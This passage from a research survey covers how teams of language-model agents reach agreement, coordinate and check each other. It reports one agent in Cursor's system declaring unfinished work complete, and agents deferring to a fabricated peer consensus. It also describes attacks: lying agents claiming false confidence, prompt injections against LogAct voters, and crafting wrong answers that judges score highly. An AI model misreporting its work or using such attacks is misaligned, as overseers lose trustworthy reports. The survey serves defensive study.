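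LeBlanc and colleagues' results for numbers show that if liars can tell different neighbours different things, exact agreement requires the honest agents to form an (F + 1)-robust network among themselves, where F is the number of liars. If three of seven fully connected agents are liars, the four honest agents form only a 2-robust network, but they need a 4-robust one. If two are liars, the five honest agents form a 3-robust network, which is just enough. If the liars must send everyone the same number, the same theory allows the seven agents to reach agreement despite three liars. The adversaries in Lee and colleagues' experiments sent everyone the same answer, so the experiments did not test liars who tell different neighbours different things.

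### Trusting an agent's own confidence

Lee and colleagues had the receiver judge each answer because an earlier protocol, CP-WBFT, relied on the sender's confidence. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed CP-WBFT in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. Each agent gives its answer with a measure of its confidence, and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. An answer supported by one agent with a confidence of 1.0 therefore beats an answer supported by six agents with a confidence of 0.95.

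Zheng and colleagues report that the protocol worked even when six of seven agents were Byzantine. But those agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini, and they answered as well as they could. The researchers used only ten questions per task, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones didn't.

The more successful version of CP-WBFT estimates confidence from the model's internal activity, using a small classifier trained to predict whether an answer is right. In a fully connected group, this raised the number of agents with the right answer from one of seven to all seven. When the agents stated their confidence instead, the group got nine of ten mathematics questions right but only three of ten questions about safe behaviour. These tests show that a group can sometimes find its most capable member, but they are poor evidence that it can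 withstand agents that lie.

Lee and colleagues tested CP-WBFT against an agent that lies. This adversary ignores the question, sends a stored answer that a weak model gave to a different question, and claims a confidence of 1.0. The table gives the accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after they communicated, in fully connected groups of seven. Every group had four strong agents, joined by two weak agents and one adversary in the first four tests and by three adversaries in the last.

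| Questions | Strong model | With CP-WBFT | With Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25, a mathematics competition | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

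In the last test, most of the honest agents were right on 93.3% of the problems with Self-Anchored Consensus and on 10% with CP-WBFT. But all four honest agents had solved every problem before they communicated, so Self-Anchored Consensus only limited the harm from the adversaries. After the discussion, the group still got one problem in 15 wrong. A plain vote on the first answers would have scored 100%, because four right answers outnumber three wrong ones.

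The protocol sometimes improved on the agents' first answers. On MATH-500, the weak agents rose from 42% to 55%, and the honest majority reached 74.6%, compared with 68% for a strong agent alone. Some of this gain may come from majority voting itself, but the main results don't include a vote on the first answers for comparison. On the 100 mathematics problems, the honest majority finished at 78%, slightly below a single strong agent's initial score of 81%.

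The attack also favours Self-Anchored Consensus. A false claim of confidence exploits CP-WBFT's greatest weakness, but agents in Self-Anchored Consensus never read that claim. The attack's wrong answers are also easy to mark down because they answer a different question. A harder test would use a plausible wrong answer, such as the result of a common algebra mistake.

Lee and colleagues tested only this kind of adversary, in groups of seven or nine, on single questions with known answers. A release team works through many steps, uses tools and has no known answer to check when deciding whether a change is safe. It also has to choose F without knowing how many of its agents will be wrong.

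The network's layout mattered much less than the choice of protocol. Lee and colleagues repeated most of their tests on a network with fewer links but the same robustness, and on a random network that they had checked for robustness. With Self-Anchored Consensus, the agents' average accuracy usually differed by at most a few percentage points between layouts.

### Choosing one answer without a leader

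Self-Anchored Consensus leaves each agent with its own final answer, but a team usually has to act on just one. Some systems use a temporary leader to settle on one. The leader proposes an answer, the others vote on it, and the team adopts it if it gets enough votes, usually a majority or two-thirds. If it doesn't, the system tries again and eventually changes the leader.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) identifies two weaknesses in this arrangement. Several bad leaders in a row can cause long delays, because every attempt involves slow model calls. A mediocre proposal can also pass when a better answer is available, because voters approve it if it beats their own answers.

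Their alternative, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Worker agents answer the question in parallel. Evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts, and send their scores to one another. Each evaluator then combines the scores for an answer by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. As with an ordinary median, a few absurd scores have little effect. The honest evaluators all do the same calculation on the same scores, so they choose the same answer without negotiating. DecentLLMs makes sure they have the same scores by using an older type of protocol that stops a sender from sending different messages to different receivers.

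On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, DecentLLMs got 71 right. Jo and Park estimated that a two-thirds vote on a leader's proposal would get 64 right and a simple majority vote would get 50. This comparison is unfair to the leader-based methods because it assumes that the leader always proposes the lowest-ranked answer that could still win the vote. A real leader would often propose a better one. The speed comparison also assumes the worst case, with all the bad leaders going first. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds however many agents were Byzantine, while the delay in the leader-based methods grew roughly in proportion to the number of bad leaders.

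The agents in DecentLLMs were also unequal. The evaluators included Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, while the workers ran on much smaller open models. Part of the system's success may come from having stronger models as judges.

Jo and Park also used a single question to test how many dishonest evaluators the system could tolerate. They started with eight honest evaluators and added up to seven that gave a malicious worker's answer full marks and every other answer zero. A correct answer still won with six dishonest evaluators. With seven, the malicious answer won even though the honest evaluators still outnumbered the dishonest ones, probably because seven identical scores shift the median more than eight scattered ones. The malicious answer was also easy to recognise, since Jo and Park had made it by inserting advertisements and changing numbers at random.

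### Whether agents can agree by talking

In DecentLLMs, ordinary code makes the final choice. Groups of language models that must agree by exchanging messages do much worse, even on a trivial task. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (*Can AI Agents Agree?*, 2026) gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these numbers. The agents had no reason to prefer any number. In each round, every agent sent all the others a proposal and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

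With no malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 games ended in a valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for agents running on Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The overall rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. A simple program would reach agreement every time, in one round, by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed.

Most of the failed groups ran out of time. In distributed computing, this is a loss of liveness (the system stops making progress), as opposed to a loss of safety (it does something wrong). Caution seems to be part of the cause. Even though all the agents were honest, Qwen3-14B succeeded 59.1% of the time when the instructions mentioned that some agents might be malicious, and 75.4% when they didn't.

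Adding agents that really were malicious made agreement even rarer, but it seldom produced a false agreement. For the release team, a stall is safer than a false agreement, because customers have to wait for the feature but can't download someone else's invoices. However, one malicious agent can hold up every release.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. Malicious agents pushed the group towards the two ends of the range. The honest agents often failed to agree even when malicious agents made up less than a third of the group, a proportion at which a suitable algorithm could have guaranteed agreement.

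Anand and Pappas then added a filter, written in ordinary code, that removed the highest and lowest proposals before the honest agents saw them. It removed as many proposals from each end as there were malicious agents. Agreement rose to about 100%. They also tested the filter when it was set for six malicious agents but there were four, two or none. The honest agents agreed in all ten games in each case. With no malicious agents and no filter, they had agreed in six games out of ten.

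The filter suits this attack because it removes the extreme numbers that the malicious agents propose. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary could evade it by proposing numbers inside the honest range. The method also requires answers that code can put in order. For example, seven security reviews would need scores before the filter could remove the highest and lowest.

Both experiments used small open models, so stronger models may do better. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) reports large differences between models when the agents have competing interests. Most of the open-source models in that study reached consensus less often than people do. Less stubborn agents reached it more often. However, stubbornness can be useful when the stubborn agent is right.

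A team is therefore better off coding the rule for combining verdicts and using language models only for the individual verdicts. The release team already does this if a program, rather than the release agent's judgement, blocks installation until both approvals arrive.

### Errors that every agent finds convincing

These filters work best when the bad answers come from a minority and look wrong to everyone else. They give little protection against a mistake that most of the honest agents share. In Self-Anchored Consensus, the model that wrote an answer also judges it, by solving the problem again. Suppose six of seven agents take the same faulty shortcut. Each of them is likely to take it again while scoring, so it gives its own wrong answer a high score and the seventh agent's right answer a low one. It then drops the right answer, just as it would drop one from a dishonest agent. The seventh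 agent drops three of the six wrong answers but still sees the other three when it revises its own.

Lee and colleagues count an agent as Byzantine if it gives wrong answers for any reason, including a lack of ability. The protocol allows for only three such agents, so its guarantee no longer applies when six are mistaken. The agents can't tell when this happens without knowing the right answer.

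A majority of agents will be wrong much more often when they share errors. If each of seven agents is wrong on 10% of questions, independently of the others, four or more will be wrong together on about one question in 370. With the mix of easy and hard cases in the three-reviewer example, the figure is about one in 12.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that an overconfident agent may give its neighbours' correct answers low scores and so keep its own wrong answer. Their results also contain a sign of the opposite problem, in which agents give up right answers for wrong ones and their own scoring doesn't prevent it. In the fully connected group that answered common-sense questions, the accuracy of the GPT-5 agents fell from 83% to 67% after the first exchange and returned to 80% after the second. The test had only 30 questions, so the exact size of the drop means little.

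In Jo and Park's detailed example, eight honest evaluators and one dishonest one scored ten answers to the same question. The winning answer was correct, with a combined score of 88.2 out of 100. But a wrong answer scored 83.0, higher than two correct ones, which scored 80.4 and 55.6. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave this wrong answer 100, its highest mark for any of the ten. Jo and Park conclude that the evaluators' scoring needs to become more reliable.

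An attacker could exploit such errors. Anyone with access to the model that the honest agents use can try wrong answers on it until one gets a high score, then send that one to the group. The attacker doesn't need to claim false confidence or send contradictory messages. None of these experiments tested this attack, so their results for crude adversaries probably overstate how well the filters would withstand a careful one.

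Using different models for the agents would make the attack harder to the extent that the models' errors differ. A team can also base the scores on something other than a model's opinion, such as whether an attempt to download another customer's invoice succeeds.

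## How agents divide and check work without a manager

The filters described so far help a group choose one answer to one question. A long task is harder to organise, because agents change the same files for hours or days and build on each other's work. Twenty authors writing the online shop without a manager would need a way to avoid repeating or undoing each other's changes, and to catch bad ones before others relied on them.

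### Locks and version numbers

The simplest way to divide work is with locks. An agent publicly claims a task from a shared list, and the others choose different tasks until it removes the claim. A lock can also stop other agents from changing a file while one agent is working on it. Locks cause trouble when an agent crashes or fails to release one. Two agents can also deadlock, meaning that each holds a lock the other needs and neither can continue.

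Optimistic concurrency lets agents work without locks and checks for conflicts only when an agent tries to save. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), every file has a version number. An agent that has read version 7 must state that number when it writes. If neither that file nor any other file it read has changed, the system saves the work as version 8. Otherwise, the system rejects the write and returns the current text, the changes since the agent last read it, and a list of other files that are out of date. It then briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

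Version numbers would have prevented the shop's earlier mix-up over the repaired invoice code. If each approval had named the version it covered, the release agent could have rejected the tester's outdated approval.

Both methods come from databases, where an operation usually takes milliseconds. An agent may take minutes between reading a file and changing it, and it often reads much more than it needs. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the problems this causes. They paired each of ten office and server-maintenance tasks with a second task designed to conflict with it, and ran every pair ten times under each method.

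In one example with two agents, a faulty update has left several services running a bad version. Agent A must find and repair them, while agent B prepares a trial copy of one service, which will later receive a small share of real traffic. A lists the services before the copy exists, so it never repairs the copy. B looks up which version to use before A has repaired the service, so it builds the copy from the bad version and, like A, reports success.

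Neither agent reasoned badly, but each relied on information that the other was about to make out of date. The copy would have been sound if they had worked one after the other, in either order. Giving them separate files to change wouldn't have helped, because they never changed the same thing.

| Method | Average speed over ten pairs | Time for the trial-copy pair | Sound copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
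| One agent after the other | 1× | 50.2 seconds | Yes |
| No coordination | About 1.5× | 31.8 seconds | No |
| Locks | 1.04× | 53.1 seconds | Yes |
| Optimistic concurrency | 0.93× | 63.7 seconds | Yes |
| CoAgent's notifications | 1.4× | 32.8 seconds | Yes |

Without coordination, only 13% of all runs ended correctly. Locks prevented most of the errors but caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run, and breaking a deadlock meant cancelling one agent's work. With optimistic concurrency, agents restarted an average of 0.95 times per run. Pairs working with this method used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text providers charge for) as agents working in turn.

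CoAgent instead notifies an agent when something it has read changes. The agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work. In the trial-copy run, B corrected a single setting and kept everything else. But in five of 100 runs, the notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered. The system must be able to undo any write that happened in the wrong order. It can't undo a payment or an email, so an agent must delay these actions until every agent ahead of it in a fixed order has finished.

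Because Lyu and colleagues designed the pairs to conflict, locks and optimistic concurrency would probably do better on ordinary work, where most changes touch different files. Even then, changes that merge cleanly as text may conflict in meaning. In *CodeCRDT* (2025), agents watched a shared document that merged all their edits automatically. None clashed as text, but a preliminary inspection suggested that 5–10% conflicted in meaning.

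### A shared log of intended actions

Locks and version numbers keep changes in order, but they don't check whether an action is a good idea. A shared log lets other agents object to an action before it happens. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a design built at Meta in which an agent first writes its intended action to a permanent log. Voters, which may be language models or ordinary programs, read the entry and add their verdicts. A separate program applies a fixed rule, such as requiring two approvals, and either releases the action or cancels it. The agent then writes the result to the log, so if it crashes, a replacement can see how far it got.

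The researchers tested voting on a set of prompt injections (hidden instructions). With no voter, an older model carried out 48.2% of the attacks. A voter with fixed rules reduced this to 1.4% but also blocked useful work. Adding a language model that could override the rules brought the agent's success on ordinary tasks to within 3% of its original level. However, tasks took 82% longer than with no voters. A language model had written the rules after examining the older model's runs on the same test, so the rules would probably work less well against unfamiliar attacks.

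A voter can approve a harmful action by mistake, and the damage is worst if that action changes the voters themselves, because anything can then pass. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore run the voters where the part of the agent that carries out actions can't reach them. When several agents act at once, a voter may also approve a payment because the account holds enough money, but another agent may spend that money before the payment goes through. Even with a log, the action itself needs a safeguard, such as a lock, a version check, or a balance check at the moment of payment.

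Balakrishnan and colleagues mainly studied single agents, each with its own log. But when six agents could read each other's logs to spot duplicated work, they did 17% more work with 41% fewer tokens.

### Isolating an agent that has got worse

Voters and critics judge one piece of work at a time, but an agent can also deteriorate while still replying promptly and in the right format. Engineers call this a gray failure. It can happen when, for instance, the agent's memory fills with outdated material or its provider changes the model.

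Some designs for catching such failures borrow from the immune system, which finds damaged cells without central control. In Darabi and colleagues' system, each agent monitors itself, and an algorithm modelled on a type of immune cell looks for abnormal behaviour. The agents pass information from neighbour to neighbour and keep estimates of how far to trust each other. Darabi and colleagues report that their system recovers substantially better than existing ones.

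In *MeshHeal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) developed a related method without the biological model. A neighbouring agent with the same skills scores every output from 0 to 1. If the score is low or the reviewer's repeated scores disagree, two reviewers discuss the output, and they replace it if it still scores 0.4 or less. This protects the current task, but a single bad output doesn't show that the agent that produced it has deteriorated.

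To find a lasting decline, MeshHeal measures how far each of the agent's scores falls below its neighbours' usual score on the same kind of work. It averages the last eight of these shortfalls and compares the result with the normal variation:

z = (x̄ − m) / max(m − p₂₅, 0.10)

In this formula, x̄ is the agent's average shortfall, and m and p₂₅ are the median and 25th percentile of the same figure for its healthy neighbours. If z reaches 1.2, two reviewers must check everything the agent produces. If z reaches 2 twice in a row, the other agents isolate it by no longer sending it ordinary work. For example, if m is 0 and p₂₅ is −0.05, the denominator is 0.10. An average shortfall of 0.15 gives z = 1.5 and leads to extra review, while a shortfall of 0.30 gives z = 3 and leads to isolation if it occurs twice in a row. An isolated agent receives an occasional trial task so that it can show it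 has recovered.

In tests with six agents, Chen and colleagues switched two to a much weaker model. The others isolated the two after averages of eight and 12 tasks. Once the researchers restored the original model, the two needed about 45 tasks to return to normal duty. With two agents degraded, the group answered 83.9% of questions correctly, compared with 80.7% for the best alternative, and used less than half as many tokens. In one pairing of strong and weak models, a fixed threshold wrongly isolated all four healthy agents, while MeshHeal, which compares agents with their neighbours, isolated none of them.

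The main test was fairly easy, since reviewers gave the weakened agents an average score of 0.08 and the healthy ones 0.89. MeshHeal also caught a milder decline. But comparing agents with their neighbours can't reveal a decline that affects them all equally. If they all run on one model and its provider makes it worse, their scores will fall together and z will hardly move.

### Critics that can block

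The shop's release team already has two critics that can block a change, the tester and the security reviewer. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger team of more than 50 agents that does financial analysis for paying customers. Planners assign the work and users approve each plan, so the team isn't leaderless, but the agents that do the work can't overrule the critics.

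The planner writes the acceptance criteria before the work starts. A critic receives the output and these criteria, then approves the output or sends it back to the agents that produced it. If those agents fail repeatedly, the system asks the user to revise the plan. The writers and critics run on models from different companies.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues examined 522 customer sessions. The critics approved the first attempt in 130. The code and chart critics led to an accepted result in 344 of the other 392, nearly all through the code critic. A final critic, which checked the whole output, succeeded in only seven of the remaining 48. Users rejected the output of the last 41, so the overall success rate was 92.1%.

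These figures don't show how many errors the critics caught. The study counts a session as faulty if a critic asked for changes, even if the first version was correct, and it couldn't measure how often this happened. It also counts a session as successful if the user didn't reject the result, but a user can miss a wrong figure in a financial report. The final critic's low rescue rate fits the earlier finding that errors that get past one check tend to be hard for the next one to catch.

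Retries used 38.6% of the credits that customers spent in the 392 sessions. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues call this figure the overhead, but it is a share of total spending. Retries added about 63% to the cost of the first attempts. The 109 sessions that needed at least six extra attempts accounted for 68% of the retry cost.

The researchers also compared the team with a single agent on one task, finding a $40 discrepancy between nine invoices and a company's expense records. The team succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, while the single agent succeeded in six of ten. When asked to verify a correct answer, the single agent changed it to a wrong one in three of five runs. The samples are small, so luck could explain much of the difference, but the last result is a reason not to rely on an agent to check its own work.

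### Checks that don't depend on an agent's opinion

A critic can share the author's mistake. An external check, such as running a program and comparing its output with a known answer, doesn't depend on any agent's opinion. The team submits a change, which goes forward only if it passes the check. But the check can miss errors in anything it doesn't test, as with the shop's test that never tried another customer's invoice.

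A recent translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, shows the value and limits of external checks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using up to 64 copies of Claude at once to translate more than half a million lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days. At least two reviewers checked each agent's work. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume that the change was wrong. Sumner monitored the process and fixed it when it failed. Early on, for instance, agents interfered with one another by running commands that set aside or erased unfinished work in their shared folder, so he had those commands banned.

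Bun also had an existing test suite of about a million checks, which didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. Anthropic, which owns Bun, reports that the new version passed the entire suite before the team adopted it, but 19 faults later came to light that the old version didn't have.

### Anthropic's compiler project

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a team of agents with no orchestrator. Carlini asked 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

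The agents coordinated through git, a tool that stores a project's files and every change to them. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git accepted the first claim and the other agent had to choose again. The agent then worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes, uploaded the result and removed its claim. Agents couldn't message each other, but they kept notes in the project for later agents. Some had ongoing jobs, such as removing duplicated code or criticising the design.

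Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because agents that rely on a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. To save time, each agent could run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. An agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell whether its latest change had broken anything. Samples differed between agents so that the team still covered all the tests.

This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each agent could pick a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single enormous test, so the extra agents didn't help. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes.

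Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that he could trust to compile the kernel correctly. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled with the agents' compiler weren't causing the problem. If it failed, an agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again until it had narrowed down the fault. This let each agent look for a different bug in different files.

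Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together. Each file worked alone, so a search for single bad files would never find these faults. Random selections seldom find them either, because if the new compiler handles a tenth of the files, a given pair will both be among them in only about one test in 100. The project therefore needed a separate method, delta debugging, which repeatedly shrinks a failing set of files to the smallest set that still fails. More generally, two changes made by agents can each pass every check alone but fail together.

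Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic tests for every change, but the problem never fully went away. The finished compiler relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off.

### Cursor's flat and layered teams

Cursor, which makes programming tools, also started without a manager, but its agents delayed one another. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes agents of equal rank that used one shared file to see what the others were doing, claim tasks and report progress. An agent had to lock the file before updating it, but agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting.

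Lin's team then replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency. This was simpler and more reliable, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. None took responsibility for a hard problem from start to finish, and they worked for long periods without making progress.

Cursor next gave the agents different roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, workers completed them without coordinating with each other, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. This solved most of the coordination problems. Hundreds of workers wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week for a web browser, which Cursor never meant for outside use and expected to have flaws.

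More central control didn't always help. Cursor added an integrator to check quality and combine the workers' changes, but hundreds of workers then had to wait for one agent. Removing the integrator helped because the workers could already handle most conflicts themselves. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* also describes a design in which a single agent planned, supervised, reviewed and merged the work. That agent stopped launching workers and started declaring unfinished work complete. The final design had no judge, and planners could pass parts of their work to planners below them.

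In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin reports that Cursor later compared an old and a new version of its layered system, using the same models and time limit. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from its manual, without seeing the tests that would grade them. After four hours, the new version passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed between 11% and 77%. The old version's range excludes a run on the model Grok 4.5, which Cursor stopped before its second hour. That run had already produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits, while the new version produced fewer than 1,000 on the same model in four hours.

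The new version included shared design documents, several kinds of reviewer and a neutral agent that resolved conflicting edits. Unlike the old integrator, this agent stepped in only when two edits conflicted, so other work didn't have to wait for it. Cursor made all these changes together, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. It also doesn't test a flat team against a layered one, because both versions had planners.

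### Why one flat team worked and the other stalled

One likely reason is that Carlini's agents had an external check. They used failing tests to decide what to do next and to judge whether they had finished. They generally took the most obvious next problem, and because there were hundreds of separate tests, these small steps added up to a working compiler. Lin mentions no equivalent of GCC for checking the browser. An agent there could make a small, safe change and count it as progress while the hard parts remained undone.

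The locks also differed. Carlini's agents created a separate file for each task they claimed, so holding one task didn't block work on another. Cursor's agents all had to update the same file, so their slowdown is evidence against a single shared lock, not against locks in general.

Carlini's agents also had more central direction than the lack of an orchestrator suggests. When they all got stuck on the kernel, a person divided the work for them by writing a new test.

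These explanations are plausible, but neither project was a controlled comparison. The teams used different models and built different products, and Cursor changed its models and instructions along with its structure. Both accounts come from people who built the systems, at companies that sell such tools. The accounts support the limited conclusion that agents can manage a long task as equals if a reliable test divides it into separate pieces. Without such a test, it seems wise to make particular agents responsible for the hard parts.

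Carlini and Cursor also reached different conclusions about how strict the checks should be. Carlini tightened them to stop new work from breaking old features. Cursor found that requiring perfect code before every saved change nearly halted its much larger team, because many agents rushed to fix the same small error. It accepted a low, steady rate of errors, and Lin suggests a final repair pass before release. The shop could similarly let its authors save imperfect code to a shared draft but still require every check to pass before the release agent installs anything.

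## How agents give in to one another and spread errors

Several checkers protect the online shop only while they judge the work separately. Once they read each other's messages, one agent can copy another's mistake, even if their blind spots are quite different.

Sometimes an agent stops working on a problem because others seem to have solved it. The security reviewer might see that the tester has approved the invoice download and only skim the code. Or it might find the missing ownership check, mention it in its notes, and approve the change anyway because the other agents have. Agents can also repeat a wrong claim until they treat it as verified, even though none of them checked it. For example, the author writes that the login code handles ownership, the tester repeats this in its report, and the reviewer cites the report as evidence.

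### A consensus that existed only in the prompt

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested how models respond when told that others have already agreed. The title refers to the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Each model had to find a reference number by linking three facts in a computer log full of irrelevant entries. Every prompt also contained a wrong number, presented as an unverified first guess.

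The models' peers existed only in the prompt, where Shehata and Li wrote that a team of named AI auditors would check the answer. They gave no opinion for a single auditor, but wrote that groups of two, three or five had all agreed on the wrong number. They surrounded the puzzle with text from three benchmarks (GAIA, SWE-bench and Multi-Challenge) but didn't score the benchmarks' own tasks. With three models, 25 combinations of auditors and 100 texts from each benchmark, they made 22,500 runs.

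| Model | Background text | No auditors | One, no opinion given | Two, said to agree | Five, said to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GAIA | 100% | 96% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | Multi-Challenge | 98% | 25% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multi-Challenge | 87% | 83% | 59% | 76% |
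| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GAIA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Multi-Challenge | 52% | 51% | 50% | 51% |

Most of the harm came from the announced agreement, since the same wrong number did little harm without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong number only once in 7,500 runs. Its Multi-Challenge scores were low because it seems to have attempted the puzzle in only about half of those runs. It solved nearly all the puzzles it attempted.

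Shehata and Li conclude that GPT-5.4 collapses at about two auditors. But the claim of agreement first appeared with the second auditor, and they never tested a single auditor that endorsed the wrong number. The partial recovery with five auditors doesn't show that larger groups are safer either, because every pair included a copy of the model under test and some of the larger groups didn't.

With two auditors and SWE-bench text, GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong number in 74% of runs. Its written reasoning suggests that it often found much of the evidence and still reported the auditors' number. A model from another company rated how much of the log evidence the reasoning cited, from 1 for none to 5 for all three facts, and the average rating fell only from 4.94 to 3.40. It is unclear how often GPT-5.4 had solved the puzzle, because a trace that cites two of the three facts can score well without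 reaching the answer.

GPT-5.4 failed differently with one auditor and Multi-Challenge text. It was right in 25% of runs and adopted the wrong number in only 7%, so in most runs it gave neither answer. This looks more like an agent leaving the work to others, though it happened with only one model and one kind of text. Reasoning traces can't settle whether it did so, because a trace without working doesn't prove that the model did no work. With GAIA text and no auditors, GPT-5.4 cited almost none of the facts and still got every answer right.

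The auditors' model family also mattered, and models often, but not always, scored lower against auditors from their own family. With GAIA text, Gemini scored 64% against five Gemini auditors, 80% against five GPT-5.4 auditors, and 87% against a mixture of all three models. With SWE-bench text, GPT-5.4 scored 29% against five GPT-5.4 auditors and 47% against five Claude auditors. With GAIA text, however, it scored higher against its own family, at 62% compared with 43% against the Claude auditors.

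The order of the names also affected accuracy. With GAIA text, GPT-5.4 scored 37% when the prompt listed Claude before GPT-5.4 and 61% when the order was reversed. The effect depended on which model was named first. In 18 comparisons of groups of three, naming Claude first lowered accuracy by an average of about 11 points, while naming either of the other models first usually raised it.

Shehata and Li argue that a description of peers is a fair substitute for real ones, because real peers' messages also reach a model as text. This is a good reason to expect that a faulty or malicious agent could sway GPT-5.4 by writing "the other reviewers have agreed". There is less reason to expect the same collapse in ordinary teamwork, where reviewers usually give reasons that an agent can examine and are seldom unanimous about a wrong answer. The experiment's auditors were also wrong whenever they had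 an opinion, so a model that ignored every peer would have looked as good as one that judged its peers well.

### The cost of standing firm

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, had 23 open models answer questions alone, then again after reading scripted responses attributed to several peers. They tested both peers that were right and peers that were wrong.

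When four peers gave the same wrong answer, the models switched to it on 22.8% of the broad-knowledge questions they had got right alone. The figure was 54.8% for hard science questions and 71.0% for short factual ones. Some of the original right answers were lucky guesses, but these don't explain the whole effect. When faced with four wrong peers, the models still gave up 14.7% of the broad-knowledge answers they had kept against one.

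Models that knew more gave in to their peers less often, but larger models gave in no less often than smaller ones. Models conformed most on questions whose answers they had little means of checking themselves. Peers were less persuasive when they claimed to be certain than when they simply stated their answer, and slightly more persuasive when they added a one-line reason.

Instructing agents to resist pressure can help them keep right answers, but it can also stop them from correcting wrong ones. On broad-knowledge questions, a published prompt called Reflection raised by 7.9 points the share of right answers that models kept when their peers were wrong. It also lowered by 15.3 points the share of wrong answers that models corrected when their peers were right. The other four prompts that demanded an immediate answer had similar trade-offs. Reflection therefore improves accuracy overall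 only if an agent is right against a wrong group about twice as often as it is wrong against a right one. That may be true of a strong agent among weak ones, but not of a weak agent among strong ones.

Reasoning step by step before answering avoided the trade-off between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer. The share of right answers kept rose by 7.2 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers corrected rose by 9.6. Reasoning had no clear effect in subjects that depend on memory. A derivation gives the model evidence that doesn't come from the group. Hussain and Nielbo expect a search or a software tool to work even better, but they haven't tested this.

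Models also weigh the same answer differently depending on who seems to have given it. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group labels, 16.7% when the peers were labeled as part of the model's own group, and 7.6% when they were labeled as part of another group. Even meaningless labels such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had an effect.

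This complicates the advice to use different models as checkers. When one peer from another group gave the right answer, the models followed their own group's wrong majority more often, 21.4% of the time. If agents see a reviewer from another company as an outsider, it may push them further towards their mistake, even if its judgement is better than theirs. The effect was only a few percentage points, and reasoning step by step removed most of the differences between groups.

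### How a false claim becomes established

In these experiments, a model faced a group that had already made up its mind. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied how a group gets there from one agent's error, using a model much like those for infectious diseases. They write sᵢ(t) for the probability that agent i has adopted a particular false claim at round t, meaning that its output states the claim or relies on it. The probability for the next round is

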